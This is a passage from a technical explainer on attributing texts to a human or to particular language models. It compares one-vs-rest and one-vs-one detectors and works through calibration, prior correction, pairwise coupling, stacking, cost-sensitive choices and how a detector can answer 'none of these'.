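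The disadvantage is that both stages have to classify a machine-written text correctly. If the human-or-machine stage detects 95% of machine texts, and the model stage identifies the right model for 90% of the texts that reach it, the system correctly attributes 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of machine texts. Human texts that wrongly reach the model stage are a worse problem, because a classifier with only model labels has to attribute them to one of the models.

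Najjar, Ashqar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution*, kept "human" as a possible answer in the model stage, so that stage could correct such a mistake. They used 300 student essays and 60 texts from each of five chatbots, all on two subjects. Their best classifiers were 98% accurate at telling human from machine text and 97% accurate at identifying the exact source, but the researchers scored the stages separately and never measured the combined system. The test set had only 120 texts. One of their neural networks recognised 12.5% of Claude's texts, probably one text out of eight.

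### The case for the simple scheme

By the early 2000s, researchers had proposed many alternatives to one-vs-rest. One family, error-correcting codes, trains detectors to separate groups of classes, such as "GPT or Claude" from "human or Gemini", and picks the class whose expected pattern of outputs best matches the actual one. Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, argued that one-vs-rest is as accurate as any other scheme if its detectors are well-tuned regularised classifiers. Regularisation penalises needlessly complicated boundaries during training, and tuning means choosing settings such as the strength of that penalty. Their main example was the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary in the widest gap between two classes and can use a function called a kernel to make that boundary curved.

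Part of their evidence was a critical review of earlier comparisons, which Ryan Rifkin later went through in a lecture. As Rifkin (2006), in *Multiclass Classification*, recounts, one team had reported error rates on a satellite-image dataset of 40.9% for one-vs-rest and 13.3% for the best code. Rifkin repeated the experiment with a different kernel and got between 7.9% and 8.2% for all five schemes. (He tuned the kernel on the test set, which he admits was cheating, but he found that the exact setting made little difference.)

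Rifkin and Klautau also ran new experiments on ten datasets, this time choosing the settings without using the test set. One-vs-rest and one-vs-one did about equally well on five of them. On the other five, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

| Dataset | Classes | One-vs-rest error | One-vs-one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 26 | **2.75%** | 3.85% |
| Optdigits | 10 | **2.73%** | 3.78% |
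| Car | 4 | 1.50% | **0.41%** |
| Abalone | 29 | 79.69% | **72.32%** |
| Spectrometer | 48 | 53.67% | **42.75%** |

"As accurate as any other" seems too strong given the last two rows. Both datasets are unusually hard, and spectrometer has only about 11 examples per class. On abalone, the gap disappeared when Rifkin and Klautau replaced the SVM with another regularised classifier, based on least squares, and the one-vs-rest error fell to 72.7%. On spectrometer, the same change lowered the error only to 52.3%.

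Better detectors often mattered more than a better scheme for combining them. Johannes Fürnkranz found that one-vs-one worked much better than one-vs-rest when the detectors were sets of learned rules. But on the letter data, his one-vs-one method had an error rate of 7.7%, compared with 2.75% for one-vs-rest with tuned SVMs.

With regularised least squares, a detector for "GPT or Claude" is a weighted combination of the detectors for the individual sources, so training it adds no information. Rifkin shows that any code that treats all the classes alike gives the same answers as one-vs-rest.

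A known weakness of one-vs-rest SVMs is that, given enough data, each one outputs yes only where its class has a probability above one half. If a text is 45% likely to be GPT's, 35% Gemini's, 15% Claude's and 5% human, all four SVMs output no, and nothing shows that GPT is the most likely source. Rifkin responds that a problem with no dominant class is very hard anyway, and that least-squares detectors still rank the most likely class first. Detectors that estimate probabilities, as most neural ones do, should as well.

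Daniely and colleagues were not surprised that all the schemes perform well with powerful detectors and enough data. They expected large differences when builders have to use linear detectors because examples or computing time are limited.

It is unclear how far the 2004 result applies to attribution today. The ten datasets were tables with at most 101 features, and none consisted of prose. The SVMs used fixed features, whereas a fine-tuned transformer (the type of neural network to which BERT and RoBERTa belong) learns its features and its boundary together. A softmax network learns one set of features from all the sources, while four one-vs-rest networks each learn their own from yes-or-no labels. Rifkin and Klautau's experiments don't show which works better. A builder can also compromise by giving one shared encoder four separate yes-or-no outputs, which takes about as much computation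 as a softmax classifier.

### Tests on language models

An early trial of one-vs-rest on language models came from the 2022 Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge, organised by MITRE, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others. Contestants received twelve named base models, including GPT-2 and BLOOM, and twelve anonymous models fine-tuned from base models. They had to match each anonymous model to its base by sending it prompts and studying the replies. This is easier than attributing a single text, because contestants can collect as many replies as the query limit allows.

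Dhanani and Rafi (2022), in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models*, put 90 prompts to every model and tried four methods. Two measured the similarity between replies, one with scores from machine translation and one with word vectors. The third was a single multi-class transformer. The fourth was one-vs-rest, with a yes-or-no transformer for each base model. They included it because a multi-class classifier needs retraining from scratch whenever a new base model comes out, and because it cannot label a text as coming from none of the known models.

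In Dhanani and Rafi's tests, all four methods did about as well as guessing, which would be right 8.3% of the time. The similarity methods reached 7.1% and 8.1%, one-vs-rest 8.8% and the best multi-class classifier 10.1%. Dhanani and Rafi concluded that the multi-class approach was better, but the 10.1% came from RoBERTa, while the one-vs-rest detectors used a smaller encoder, DistilBERT. A multi-class DistilBERT scored 9.3%, which is only about five more correct answers than one-vs-rest on 1,080 replies. The training set was also tiny, with about 80 positive examples for each detector and eleven times as many negative ones.

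In the contest, the multi-class system matched six of the twelve models and came fourth, while the winner matched seven. Random guessing would match far fewer than six, so combining the evidence from 90 replies evidently helped, and the scores for single replies did not predict the final result well.

One-vs-rest did better in a companion study. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) attempted the same task with ten base models and ten fine-tuned ones. They trained ten one-vs-rest BERT detectors, reusing each model's positive examples as negative examples for the other nine. With about 150 prompts chosen to bring out differences in the base models' training data, the detectors matched six models correctly. Training them first on replies to 10,000 general prompts raised that to eight. A set of hand-written rules matched five. But the researchers didn't try a softmax classifier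 on the same data, so the improvement may have come from the extra training data and is weak evidence about one-vs-rest itself.

They also noticed that the detectors with the best ROC curves did not produce the most correct matches. An ROC curve plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves, so it measures each detector separately. The final answer depends on how the detectors' confidences compare on the same text. A GPT detector can rank GPT's texts above all others, but the classifier will still attribute most of them to Gemini if the Gemini detector's confidences are usually higher.

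ROC curves are a common source of confusion about the term "one-vs-rest". An ROC curve needs two classes, so researchers often evaluate a multi-class system by drawing one curve per source, treating that source as positive and everything else as negative. Many papers use the term only for this way of scoring, and the system being scored is a single softmax classifier.

Gromadzki and colleagues tested a much larger set of detectors, one for each of 21 language models. They counted a text as human only if all 21 confidences were below 0.5. This method classified 71.3% of texts correctly, while a single human-or-machine detector classified 99.6% of tokens correctly on the same test set. Together, the 21 detectors caught 98.8% of machine-written texts, but only 65.6% of the texts they flagged were machine-written.

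The likely reason is that false alarms add up. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts, independently of the others, a human text has a 66% chance of being flagged by at least one of 21 detectors. With six detectors, the chance is 26%, and accuracy rose to 80.6% when Gromadzki and colleagues used six, five for model families and one for a GPT model. But they had no detector for human writing. In the usual one-vs-rest scheme, a human detector with a confidence of 0.95 would overrule a false alarm with a confidence of 0.6. The experiment is therefore better evidence against calling a text machine-written whenever any detector flags it than against one-vs-rest. Gromadzki and colleagues also didn't measure how often the system named the right model.

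The individual detectors were right 78% to 95% of the time in validation. The task was hard because the negative examples included text from closely related models, such as other sizes of Qwen for a Qwen detector. Gromadzki and colleagues also trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen language model. A single linear boundary may not have been able to separate a model whose style lies between those of related models.

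### Does a new source need only one new detector?

The first of Dhanani and Rafi's reasons is only partly right. If a builder adds Llama to the four sources, with another 1,000 texts, the new detector learns from 1,000 positive and 4,000 negative examples and can distinguish Llama from the other four. But the four old detectors were trained without Llama texts as negative examples. The GPT detector learned the features that separate GPT texts from those by humans, Claude and Gemini, and if Llama texts share those features, it may give one a confidence of 0.95. The system then identifies that text correctly only if the Llama detector's confidence is above 0.95, and training the Llama detector doesn't lower the GPT detector's confidence.

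To fix this properly, the builder has to retrain the old detectors with Llama's texts among the negatives. Five detectors then train on 5,000 texts each, or 25,000 texts per training pass, compared with 5,000 for retraining a softmax classifier from scratch. Training only the Llama detector also takes 5,000, so it saves no computation over softmax if the networks are the same size. But this shortcut leaves the old detectors unchanged, which matters if someone has already tested them and set their thresholds.

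One-vs-one comes closer to what Dhanani and Rafi wanted. The builder trains four new detectors on 2,000 texts each, one for Llama against each old source. The six old detectors can stay unchanged, because if all four new detectors attribute a text to Llama, Llama has four votes and no other source can have more than three. But adding a twenty-first source would require twenty new detectors.

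## How should the detectors' confidences be combined?

Attributing a text to the source whose detector gives the highest confidence works only if a confidence of 0.7 means the same thing for every detector, which is rarely true of detectors trained separately.

One reason is that different kinds of classifier use different scales. An SVM outputs a distance from its boundary, which can be any number, while a neural network usually outputs a value between 0 and 1. Even on a shared scale, some classifiers are under-confident and others over-confident. According to scikit-learn's manual page *Probability calibration*, random forests tend to keep their confidences too far from 0 and 1, and linear SVMs even more so. Large neural networks are often over-confident, as Arad and Rosset (2025) found with a BERT classifier of newsgroup posts in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware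 Isotonic Techniques*.

The mix of texts used to train each detector also affects its confidence. Suppose a text could equally well have come from any of four sources. A perfect Claude detector gives it 0.5 if half of the detector's training texts were Claude's, and a perfect GPT detector gives it 0.25 if a quarter of its training texts were GPT's. The highest-confidence rule would then name Claude solely because of the difference in training mix.

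Training the detectors together removes some of these differences. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) gave a single network one yes-or-no output per class and trained all the outputs on the same examples. On two image datasets, the network was about as accurate as a softmax classifier, and its confidences stayed closer to its accuracy than the softmax classifier's did when the test images were corrupted. But outputs that share a network can still be over-confident to different degrees.

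Suppose four separate detectors give a text these confidences: human 0.62, GPT 0.55, Claude 0.70 and Gemini 0.10. Each detector's training set was balanced, with half the texts from its own source and half from the other three. Claude has the highest confidence, but the four confidences add up to 1.97, when they should add up to 1 because only one source wrote the text.

### Calibrating each detector

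A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the texts to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 come from its source, and similarly for other confidences. Calibration keeps the detector unchanged and learns a function *g* that replaces each raw confidence *f* with a better calibrated one, *g*(*f*).

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained an SVM and then fitted an S-shaped curve that turned its scores into probabilities. The method, now called Platt scaling, also works on a detector that already outputs a confidence. The builder first converts the confidence to log-odds, *s* = log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and then computes

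*g*(*f*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*αs* + *β*)).

There are only two numbers to learn. An *α* below 1 pulls confidences towards the middle, which corrects over-confidence, and *β* moves them all up or down. The builder picks the pair that minimises

−Σ [*y* log *g*(*f*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *g*(*f*))]

over a set of texts of known origin, where *y* is 1 if the text came from the detector's source and 0 if it didn't. This sum, the log loss, penalises confident mistakes heavily.

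Suppose the Claude detector is over-confident, and the fit gives *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0. Its confidence of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Halving that gives 0.42, or a confidence of 0.60. If the human detector needs no correction, its 0.62 is now the highest of the four, and the system names a human instead of Claude.

The conversion to log-odds matters. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. For yes-or-no classifiers, Platt scaling on log-odds was one of the three best methods on average. Platt scaling applied directly to the confidences, as in scikit-learn, made predictions worse on one of the three benchmarks.

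Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S-shaped curve. It assumes only that a higher raw confidence should never lead to a lower calibrated one. The builder looks for the function *g* that minimises

Σᵢ (*g*(*fᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)², subject to *g*(*fᵢ*) ≤ *g*(*fⱼ*) whenever *fᵢ* ≤ *fⱼ*.

An algorithm called "pool adjacent violators" finds it quickly. Suppose the Claude detector gives six texts confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and Claude wrote the second, fifth and sixth. The algorithm starts from the labels in that order: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 in second place comes before a 0, which breaks the rule, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. The next 0 is lower than 0.5, so it joins the group and the average falls to 0.33. The final values are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1.

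This calibrated detector would turn a raw confidence of 0.70 into complete certainty based on two texts. With thousands of texts, the steps are smaller and so is the problem, but isotonic regression can still output exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of the scale. In Berta and colleagues' experiments, smooth functions did better than stepwise methods, and a version of isotonic regression that joins the steps with straight lines did better than the standard one.

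Both methods need held-out texts, which the detector didn't see in training. A large network can nearly memorise its training set. It might give 0.99 to nearly every GPT text there and be right each time, so a curve fitted to those texts would leave 0.99 unchanged. On new texts, the same confidence might be right only 85% of the time. If texts are scarce, the builder can divide them into, say, five parts, train on four and calibrate on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for calibration. The held-out texts also have to resemble those the detector will be used on.

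### Correcting for how common each source is

Calibration on balanced texts makes a detector's confidence right for a world in which half of all texts come from its source. With four equally common sources, the true share is a quarter. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for moving a probability from one share to another. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. If the share was *b* in the calibration texts and is *b*′ in use, then

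new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

For *b* = 0.5 and *b*′ = 0.25, the factor is one-third. We assume from here on that the four detectors are calibrated for balanced texts, so their confidences of 0.62, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.10 need only this correction.

| | Human | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| Odds | 1.63 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 0.11 | |
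| Odds divided by three | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.04 | |
| Corrected confidence | 0.352 | 0.289 | 0.438 | 0.036 | 1.115 |
| Divided by the total | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The correction removes most of the sum's excess over one. It also brings every confidence below 0.5, so with a yes-or-no cutoff at 0.5, all four detectors would now output no, whereas three would have output yes before the correction.

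Dividing the odds by three is the same as subtracting log 3, or 1.10, from the log-odds, which is Platt scaling with *α* = 1 and *β* = −1.10. Platt scaling therefore makes this correction if the held-out texts contain each source in its true share. Dividing the odds by three as well would then correct twice and make all the confidences too low.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the share of positive texts changes, while the positives and the negatives each remain the same kind of text. The negatives in a one-vs-rest system can easily violate this assumption, because "the rest" is a mixture whose proportions can change. If 70% of the texts in use are human and each model accounts for 10%, humans wrote 78% of the texts that aren't Claude's, compared with a third in training. Applying the formula to each detector and dividing each result by their total gives human 0.70 and Claude 0.18 for the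 example text.

It's better to adjust for the new shares last. The builder computes the four probabilities for equal shares, multiplies each by its source's new share divided by its old one, and then divides each result by their total. Here, the builder multiplies the human probability, 0.32, by 0.70/0.25 and each model's probability by 0.10/0.25. After the division, the probabilities are human 0.76, GPT 0.09, Claude 0.14 and Gemini 0.01. This method requires only that the kind of text each source produces stays the same when the shares change.

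Either way the answer has changed from Claude to human without any change in the text, so a system needs some estimate of the shares where it will work. Often nobody has a good one when the detectors are in training. Elkan considers balanced training data reasonable in that case, since the user can apply the formula later. (The shares also decide how often an accusation is right when machine-written texts are rare.)

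### Making the confidences add up to one

Exactly one of the four sources wrote the text, so the corrected confidences of perfect detectors would add up to one and need no further step. These add up to 1.115, so at least one of the detectors is wrong about this text, but the total doesn't identify which.

Normalisation divides each confidence by the total, which spreads the excess in proportion. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, showed how to combine calibrated yes-or-no estimates into probabilities for several classes, and tested this on tasks that included sorting texts into categories. Arad and Rosset describe the usual procedure that grew out of this work, which is to calibrate each class separately and then divide by the sum. *An Empirical Study of MAUC in Multi-class Problems with Uncertain Cost Matrices* (2012)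 adopted normalisation because it was recommended in an earlier comparison of several ways to combine calibrated confidences.

Normalisation assumes that one of the known sources wrote the text. It also hides cases where every detector is unsure, because dividing low confidences by their small total makes them look higher.

Arad and Rosset also point out that calibrating each detector separately assumes that, once a detector's own confidence is known, the other detectors' confidences add no information about whether its source wrote the text. This seems implausible here. A text with 0.70 from the Claude detector and 0.62 from the human detector is surely less likely to be Claude's than a text with 0.70 from the Claude detector and 0.05 from the others. Normalisation lowers the first text's probability for Claude, as it should, but not necessarily by the right amount.

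Claude ends up only slightly ahead, with 0.39 compared with 0.32 for human. Its raw figure of 0.70 was higher because the Claude detector assumed that the text was as likely to come from Claude as from all the other sources together. The human and GPT detectors made the same assumption about their own sources and also gave them probabilities above 0.5. If the final probabilities are right, a system that names Claude for such texts will be wrong 61% of the time.

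Neither dividing by the total nor dividing all the odds by three changes the order of the sources. A system that only has to name the most likely source could skip both steps here. The probabilities matter once someone sets a threshold for abstaining, compares confidences across texts or gives different weights to different mistakes.

How well the combined confidences perform depends on the calibration method and the measure used. Arad and Rosset ranked eight options, including no calibration, on two collections of texts sorted by topic. By log loss, one-vs-rest isotonic regression with normalisation had an average rank of 7.3 on one collection and 8.0 on the other, both worse than no calibration. This is probably because log loss heavily penalises a confidence of exactly zero in the correct class. On the first collection, the same method ranked best by another measure, the average gap between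 confidence and actual frequency for each class. Arad and Rosset's remedy fits one shared curve for all classes and includes the normalisation in the quantity that the fit minimises. It ranked first on both collections by log loss.

In Berta and colleagues' comparison, one-vs-rest Platt scaling on log-odds came fifth on average among the multi-class methods. It was about a hundred times faster than the best one-vs-rest method, which fits a spline (a flexible smooth curve).

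### Combining pairs of sources

One-vs-one systems usually combine their detectors by majority vote. Hastie and Tibshirani (1998), in *Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, objected that a vote discards each detector's confidence. Suppose six one-vs-one detectors score the same text. Each row below gives made-up confidences for one source against each of the others.

| | Against human | Against GPT | Against Claude | Against Gemini | Votes | Sum |
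|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 2 | 2.21 |
| GPT | 0.20 | – | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Claude | 0.54 | 0.60 | – | 0.90 | 3 | 2.04 |
| Gemini | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0 | 0.25 |

Claude wins all three of its comparisons, two of them narrowly. The human label loses narrowly to Claude and wins its other two comparisons by a wide margin.

Pairwise coupling looks for four probabilities that would explain all six comparisons. If the sources have probabilities *pᵢ*, the detector for sources *i* and *j* should give *i* a confidence of

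*rᵢⱼ* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

There are six such equations but only three independent unknowns, because the four probabilities must add up to one. An exact solution therefore rarely exists. The comparisons can even contradict one another, with human judged likelier than GPT, GPT likelier than Claude, and Claude likelier than human. Hastie and Tibshirani choose the probabilities whose implied comparisons are closest to the observed ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

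Their algorithm starts from a guess at the probabilities and works out the comparisons it implies. It then multiplies each source's probability by the observed sum of its confidences divided by the implied sum, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and repeats until they stop changing. For the table above, this gives human 0.44, GPT 0.18, Claude 0.35 and Gemini 0.03, so coupling picks a different source from the vote. Hastie and Tibshirani prove that the final order always matches the order of the sums in the last column, so a system that only has to name the source can skip the algorithm.

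Coupling helped most on problems that its developers designed themselves. In one, it cut the error rate from 44.9% to 35.8%. On five real datasets, with simple linear detectors, its error rate was always within 0.3 percentage points of voting's. With SVMs the differences were larger, but they sometimes favored coupling and sometimes voting. Wu, Lin and Weng, in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, later proposed two other ways to find the probabilities, both of which reduce to solving systems of linear equations. They found both more stable than voting or the original coupling method.

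Coupling doesn't solve the problem of detectors scoring texts from sources they weren't trained on. If a human wrote this text, the GPT-or-Gemini detector's 0.90 for GPT is close to meaningless, but coupling still treats it as evidence about GPT.

Voting also works when several complete attribution systems each name one source, and a cautious builder can require them to be unanimous.

### A second classifier on top

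In stacking, a second classifier learns how to combine the confidences, so the builder doesn't have to choose a rule. It takes the four confidences as input and learns to predict the true source. It could learn, for instance, that humans wrote most of the texts to which the Claude detector gives 0.70 and the human detector gives 0.62. Normalisation can't capture such patterns. The builder has to train the second classifier on held-out texts, for the same reason as in calibration.

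A simple version computes a score for each source,

*zᵢ* = *bᵢ* + Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* log *fⱼ*,

and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. For four sources it has 16 weights and four constants to learn, compared with a total of eight numbers for four Platt curves.

The closest evidence comes from Berta and colleagues, who tested this formula, under the name "matrix scaling", for calibrating the outputs of a single multi-class classifier. Without penalties, it overfitted and did hardly better than temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number for all classes. With penalties suited to the number of classes and the amount of data, it ranked first on average. Three general-purpose classifiers built from many decision trees mostly did worse than methods designed for calibration.

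The advantage of the penalised version depended on the number of classes. On datasets with three classes, it beat the one-vs-rest spline method less than half the time. It won more often once the comparison included datasets with four, five and six classes, and the one-vs-rest methods did much worse on image collections with up to 200 classes. The two approaches perform about equally well at close to four classes, so Platt scaling followed by normalisation seems a sensible default for an attribution system with four sources. With 20 sources and plenty of held-out texts, the case for a penalised second classifier is much stronger.

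These experiments didn't involve attribution. Berta and colleagues used tables and images and list language models among the areas still to explore, while Arad and Rosset's text classifiers sorted documents by subject. Texts by two versions of one model family may produce errors that are more closely linked than any in those datasets, which would favour stacking. This is a guess, but a builder can check it with little effort by trying several rules on the same held-out confidences.

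### When some mistakes cost more than others

Naming the most likely source is the best policy only if all mistakes are equally bad. Elkan gives the general rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of naming source *i* when source *j* wrote the text, the expected cost of naming *i* is

Σⱼ *P*(*j*) *C*(*i*, *j*),

where *P*(*j*) is the probability of source *j*.

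Suppose a teacher decides that attributing a student's own essay to a model costs 5, that every other mistake costs 1 and that a correct answer costs nothing. With the normalised probabilities of 0.32 for human, 0.26 for GPT, 0.39 for Claude and 0.03 for Gemini, the expected costs are:

| Answer | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.26 + 0.39 + 0.03 | **0.68** |
| GPT | 5 × 0.32 + 0.39 + 0.03 | 2.02 |
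| Claude | 5 × 0.32 + 0.26 + 0.03 | 1.89 |
| Gemini | 5 × 0.32 + 0.26 + 0.39 | 2.25 |

The best answer is "human", although Claude is more likely. The choice isn't sensitive to the figure of 5, because "human" is the best answer whenever the penalty for a false accusation is more than about 1.2 times the penalty for another mistake. Only the ratios between the penalties matter.

Unequal losses can also work against the human label. Someone tracing a disinformation campaign may care much more about whether a machine wrote a text than about which machine did. The coupled probabilities are 0.44 for human, 0.35 for Claude and 0.21 for the other two models combined. If confusing two models has a loss of 0.2 and every other mistake has a loss of 1, naming Claude has an expected loss of 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.21, or 0.48, and naming a human has an expected loss of 0.56. Claude is the better answer, even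 though human is the most likely single source, because the three models together are more likely than a human.

With two possible answers, the rule reduces to a threshold. If a false accusation is five times as bad as a miss, a detector should say "machine" only when the probability of a machine is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A builder could get a similar effect by giving human texts five times as much weight in training and keeping the threshold at 0.5. Elkan advises against this for the two kinds of classifier the paper examines, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because changing the balance of the training data has little effect on what they learn. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards. This also lets a teacher and an investigator use the same detectors with different thresholds, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated.

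## How can a detector answer "none of these"?

The last example allowed four answers, and all four are wrong if the text came from a fifth model. A detector needs a rule for when to abstain, and the rule has to work on texts from sources absent from the training data.

Softmax probabilities add up to one however low the scores are, so a threshold on the highest probability isn't enough. A threshold of 0.7 rejects texts whose probability is spread over several sources, but it accepts a text that looks nothing like three of the sources and only a little like the fourth. If the scores are −2 for GPT and −9 for human, Claude and Gemini, softmax gives GPT a probability of 0.997, while four one-vs-rest detectors with the same scores would all output no. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tests independent outputs in image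 classifiers for the same reason.

### A formula that includes "none"

Suppose the calibrated confidences for a text are 0.08 for human, 0.12 for GPT, 0.20 for Claude and 0.05 for Gemini. They add up to 0.45, so normalising them to sum to 1 raises Claude to 0.44, although the Claude detector's output implies an 80% chance that something else wrote the text.

Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, derive an alternative from a theory of how to combine evidence. It treats each confidence *pᵢ* as the probability that detector *i* outputs yes, and treats the four outputs as independent, like four coin tosses. The chance that all four are no is

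Πⱼ (1 − *pⱼ*) = 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.615.

The chance that only the Claude detector outputs yes is 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.20 × 0.95, or 0.154. This is the first product multiplied by 0.20/0.80, which is Claude's odds. Two sources can't both have written the text, so the method discards every combination with two or more yes outputs. Five cases remain, one for each source and one for "none". Dividing each by their total cancels the common factor and leaves

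*P*(*i*) = *oᵢ* / (1 + Σⱼ *oⱼ*) and *P*(none) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ *oⱼ*),

where *oᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*). Each source's weight is its odds, and the weight of "none" is 1.

| | Human | GPT | Claude | Gemini | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.05 | – |
| Normalised | 0.18 | 0.27 | **0.44** | 0.11 | – |
| Weight | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.250 | 0.053 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.03 | **0.66** |

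The formula is softmax with a fifth source whose score is always 0. For the text that softmax over the four sources alone attributed to GPT with a probability of 0.997, this formula gives GPT a probability of 0.12 and "none" 0.88.

The independence assumption is false, because GPT and Gemini can't both have written the same text. If a text certainly came from one of those two, with each equally likely, perfect detectors would give GPT and Gemini 0.5 each and the others zero. Both odds are then 1, so the formula gives "none" a probability of one-third when it should be zero.

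The formula makes the same error on the text from the previous section, whose corrected confidences were about 0.35, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.04. These add up to 1.12, which gives no reason to suspect a missing source. The formula still gives "none" 36% and Claude 28%, so a system that used it would decline to name a source.

The result also depends on the source frequencies assumed when calibrating the detectors. Before the correction for four equally common sources, the confidences for that text were 0.62, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.10, for which the formula gives "none" 16%. The correction divided every source's odds by three but left the weight of "none" at 1, so that weight is better treated as a setting than as an estimate of how common outsiders are. A builder can choose a different value using held-out texts, ideally including some from models that the detectors weren't trained on.

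### Ambiguous texts and unfamiliar ones

A system may have to abstain because two known sources fit a text about equally well, or because no known source fits it. Cheng and colleagues' rule separates these cases. If "none" has the highest probability, the system reports an unknown source. If a known source has the highest probability but is below a threshold, the system reports that the text is ambiguous. Suppose the confidences are 0.02 for human, 0.60 for GPT, 0.05 for Claude and 0.58 for Gemini. The formula gives GPT 0.38, Gemini 0.35 and "none" 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the text is ambiguous, but an investigator can still use the result "GPT or Gemini".

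A detector can set its threshold for ambiguity by assigning penalties to wrong answers and to giving no answer. If a wrong name has a penalty of 1 and no answer has a penalty of 0.3, naming a source with probability *p* has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the detector should name it only when *p* is above 0.7. Cheng and colleagues credit Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, with proving that such a threshold is the best possible rule. The proof assumes that the probabilities are correct and that every text comes from a known source.

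Abstaining on enough texts can remove most of a detector's errors. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a human-or-machine detector of Russian text had an error rate of 4.68% when it answered every text and 0.59% when it answered only half of them. The study doesn't recommend a threshold, because choosing one after seeing the results would fit it to those results. Its planned abstention policy relies on properties of the text that a user can check before running the detector, such as length and genre, rather than on the detector's confidence.

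### Confident mistakes

All these rules work only if the detectors give low confidences to unfamiliar texts. One-vs-rest training doesn't ensure that, because "the rest" contains only the other known sources. In the earlier comma example, the Gemini detector's cut was at 6.5 commas per hundred words. A new model that uses 20 is unlike GPT, Claude and Gemini, but its texts are so far on Gemini's side of the cut that the Gemini detector would give them a higher confidence than it gives most of Gemini's own texts. The odds formula would then give "none" almost no probability.

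Most research on this problem comes from general machine learning. The experiments in this part of the section classified images or sorted texts by topic, and none attributed texts to language models.

Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, trained an ordinary classifier on pictures of clothing and set a threshold on its uncertainty that accepted 95% of such pictures. It rejected only 38% of handwritten digits and 18% of photographs of house numbers. They also tested a network that learned to reconstruct its input as well as classify it. For each class, they measured how far the training images lay from the class's centre in the network's internal representation, and rejected any new image that was unusually far from it. This method rejected 91% of the digits and 89% of the house numbers.

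Padhy and colleagues tested whether the one-vs-rest design helps by itself by comparing one-vs-rest image networks with softmax ones. They also tried a distance-based version, in which the confidence for a class is 2/(1 + e^*d*) and *d* is the distance from the class's centre. An input at the centre gets 1 and one at a distance of 3 gets about 0.09, so no input can get a high confidence just by being far on the right side of a boundary. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

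| Classes in training | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | One-vs-rest | Distance-based one-vs-rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Other objects | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.68 |
| 10 | House numbers | 0.70 | **0.89** | 0.62 |
| 100 | Other objects | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | House numbers | 0.64 | **0.67** | 0.60 |

Plain one-vs-rest had a clearly better AUROC than softmax with ten classes, but hardly better with a hundred. The distance-based version came last every time, which is surprising given its design. Padhy and colleagues found that it gave similarly low confidences to unfamiliar images and to familiar images that it misclassified. This lowers its AUROC, which is calculated as if every familiar image should get a high confidence, even a misclassified one. They also measured accuracy among the images above each confidence threshold, counting every unfamiliar image as an error, and both one-vs-rest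 versions beat softmax on that measure. It seems better suited to attribution, because a system should withhold a wrong name whatever the reason for the error.

Plain one-vs-rest did less well in their only test on text. They trained a small BERT network to sort requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types, then added requests of other types. At high confidences, plain one-vs-rest had trouble separating the new types from the familiar ones. The distance-based version separated them better but was slightly less accurate than softmax on familiar requests (88.9% versus 90.2%).

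Cheng and colleagues combined distances with their odds formula. Their network learns a centre for each class and a cut-off distance around it. They trained it on a mixture of the one-vs-rest and softmax objectives because one-vs-rest training alone can reduce accuracy when there are many classes. With ten classes, AUROC averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images was 0.947, compared with 0.916 for an ordinary softmax network. With a hundred classes, it was 0.815, compared with 0.766. Part of this gain came from the distances, since a distance-based network with softmax training reached 0.936 with ten classes and 0.790 with a hundred.

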